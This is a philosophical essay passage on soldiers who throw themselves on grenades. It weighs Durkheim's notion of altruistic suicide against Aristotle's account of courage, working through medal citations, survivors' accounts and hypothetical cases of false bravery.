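Rescuers usually have some chance of survival, but *Falling on a grenade, living to tell tale*, a Marine Corps article by White (2014), calls covering a grenade with one's body "almost certain death". For most cases, then, we have only the official medal citation. One, published by the National Medal of Honor Museum, describes a Marine with "only precious seconds to decide". He saw that he could not reach the opening of an enemy foxhole in time and that throwing the grenade in any direction would hit some of his comrades, so he held it against his body. By contrast, the citation for Private First Class Anderson, in the U.S. Army's *Vietnam* collection, says that he "unhesitatingly" grasped a grenade that rolled up beside his head. Officers write citations to justify medals, and nobody could ask either man what he had thought, so the citations are better evidence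 of what the men did than of what they were thinking.

Jack Lucas, a Marine, was 17 when he covered two grenades on Iwo Jima in 1945. One failed to explode, and he lived for another 63 years with more than 200 pieces of shrapnel in his body. He said he had shouted to the others to get out and "did a Superman dive at the grenades". Kyle Carpenter, the Marine who lost an eye in Afghanistan, has said he doesn't remember covering the grenade. He remembers a feeling like warm water pouring over him, which was his own blood, and thinking about his family. His comrades worked out what he had done from his wounds and the marks of the blast. He can't tell us why he did it, but he may still have had a reason.

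The American sociologist Joseph Blake studied such deaths in "Death by Hand Grenade" (1978), using records of Medal of Honor recipients. He treated them as what the French sociologist Émile Durkheim called altruistic suicide, in which a person is so bound up with a group that he puts little value on his own life. Blake found that these deaths were more common in close-knit units. *Durkheim's "Heroic Suicide" in Military Combat*, a later study listed on suicideinfo.ca, examined 125 Medal of Honor cases and likewise found more of them among elite troops.

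Elite troops may see more fighting at close quarters, and medal records leave out the men who could have covered a grenade but took shelter instead. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't follow that these men put little value on their own lives, because someone who cares more about his comrades will more often think their lives worth dying for. Such a man may still mind dying very much, as Aristotle's brave man does, whereas Durkheim's description would fit someone who no longer minded.

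### Four soldiers who only look brave

Suppose a soldier covers the grenade because he wants to die. The others live, and nobody watching could tell him from Urmson's soldier. Philosophers disagree about how to separate the two. Michael Cholbi counts a man who covers a grenade to save his unit as a suicide, according to *Suicide*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The man doesn't intend to die, but he accepts his death as part of what he rationally chooses to do, and for Cholbi that makes the self-killing intentional.

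A soldier who covers a grenade to save others wants something different from one who does it to die. The first will shield himself if he has time, while the second has no reason to. John Carmichael, a British sergeant in the First World War, put his steel helmet over a grenade and stood on the helmet. Matthew Croucher, a Royal Marine, pinned one down with his rucksack in Afghanistan in 2008. Both survived. Motives can be mixed, though. A soldier who is tired of life may still jump to save his friends, as he would have done in happier times. His despair then makes the act easier without being his reason for it, like the quiet street in the lawnmower experiment.

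Another man jumps on the grenade for glory. He would not do it if nobody could find out who had saved the squad. He meets Aristotle's first condition, because he knows what he is doing, but he chooses the act for the sake of his reputation. His comrades' danger matters to him only as an opportunity, so he misses the best reason for jumping.

The third man has been drilled until he dives on anything that looks like a grenade. Skilled people also respond without thinking, so he can be hard to tell apart from someone with Annas's kind of training until the situation changes. The drilled man would throw himself on a grenade even in an empty field, where he ought to run. According to HistoryNet, Douglas Dickey, a 20-year-old Marine, threw himself on one grenade in Vietnam in 1967, pulled a second one underneath him and saved five men. A fixed reflex probably wouldn't have led him to pull in the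 second grenade.

A man who covers a grenade only because an officer orders him to is in a similar position, since he does a fine thing only because the order happens to be a good one. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were stronger and stronger electric shocks. In three versions that Badhwar discusses, 65 per cent continued to the end. Seventeen people had stopped by the time the stranger first demanded that the experimenter let him go, and Badhwar thinks they probably had some real justice, courage and compassion. They noticed that they now had a reason to stop, and they acted on it.

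The fourth man serves in the SS. A partisan throws a grenade into a lorry full of men on their way to shoot villagers, and the SS man covers it so that the others can carry on. This takes as much nerve as what Urmson's soldier does. In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Foot says that a virtue may fail to operate as a virtue in some people, just as a poison doesn't act as a poison everywhere it occurs. On her view we can say that the act took courage and still decline to call it an act of courage. If he did it because the other men were his friends, he responded to a real reason but ignored a much stronger one, the villagers' lives. If he was a young conscript who had no way of knowing where the lorry was going, he may have acted as well as Urmson's soldier did.

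### Deciding what kind of person to become

People are partly responsible for which of these men they become. Aristotle says that someone who has thrown a stone cannot call it back, but that it was up to him whether to throw it. In the same way, a man who has become unjust cannot stop being unjust merely by wishing to, though he once had a choice about the acts that made him so.

In 2019 Darryn Frost and Steven Gallant, a prisoner on day release, helped to fight off a man who was stabbing people near London Bridge. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* reports Frost's account of how he became able to do this. Growing up in South Africa, he saw the violence of apartheid and bullying at school, and he taught himself to "override" his fear when somebody else needed help. He admitted that this had sometimes got him into trouble, and joked that his girlfriend thought he had a death wish.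 So he kept this trait knowing roughly how it might harm him. Gallant, who was serving a sentence for murder, told a parole board that the killing had come partly from an unhealthy belief about violence, and that his actions at London Bridge were "more instinctive and selfless".

At this earlier stage it is reasonable for a person to think about himself. He can ask what a brave life is usually like to live and how likely it is to kill him, and the odds will often favour courage. But if these are his only reasons, he has the attitude that D'Souza criticises. A beginner may have better reasons. Perhaps he once left a friend to face something alone, and doesn't want to be a person who does that. He doesn't yet have the virtue, but he sees some of what a brave person would see, and he can choose to act on it.

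Hardly anyone decides in advance what to do about a grenade, but choices such as whether to own up when someone else is getting the blame, or to go back for a man who has fallen behind, gradually settle what people will do when they have no time to decide.

A man who decides to have a child knows that he will probably become someone who would run into a burning house for her. He doesn't have the child for that reason, and he may hope he never has to do it, but he accepts the risk as part of loving her. A recruit who lets himself care about the men he serves with accepts a similar risk, and he can do so knowing that he may one day die for them.
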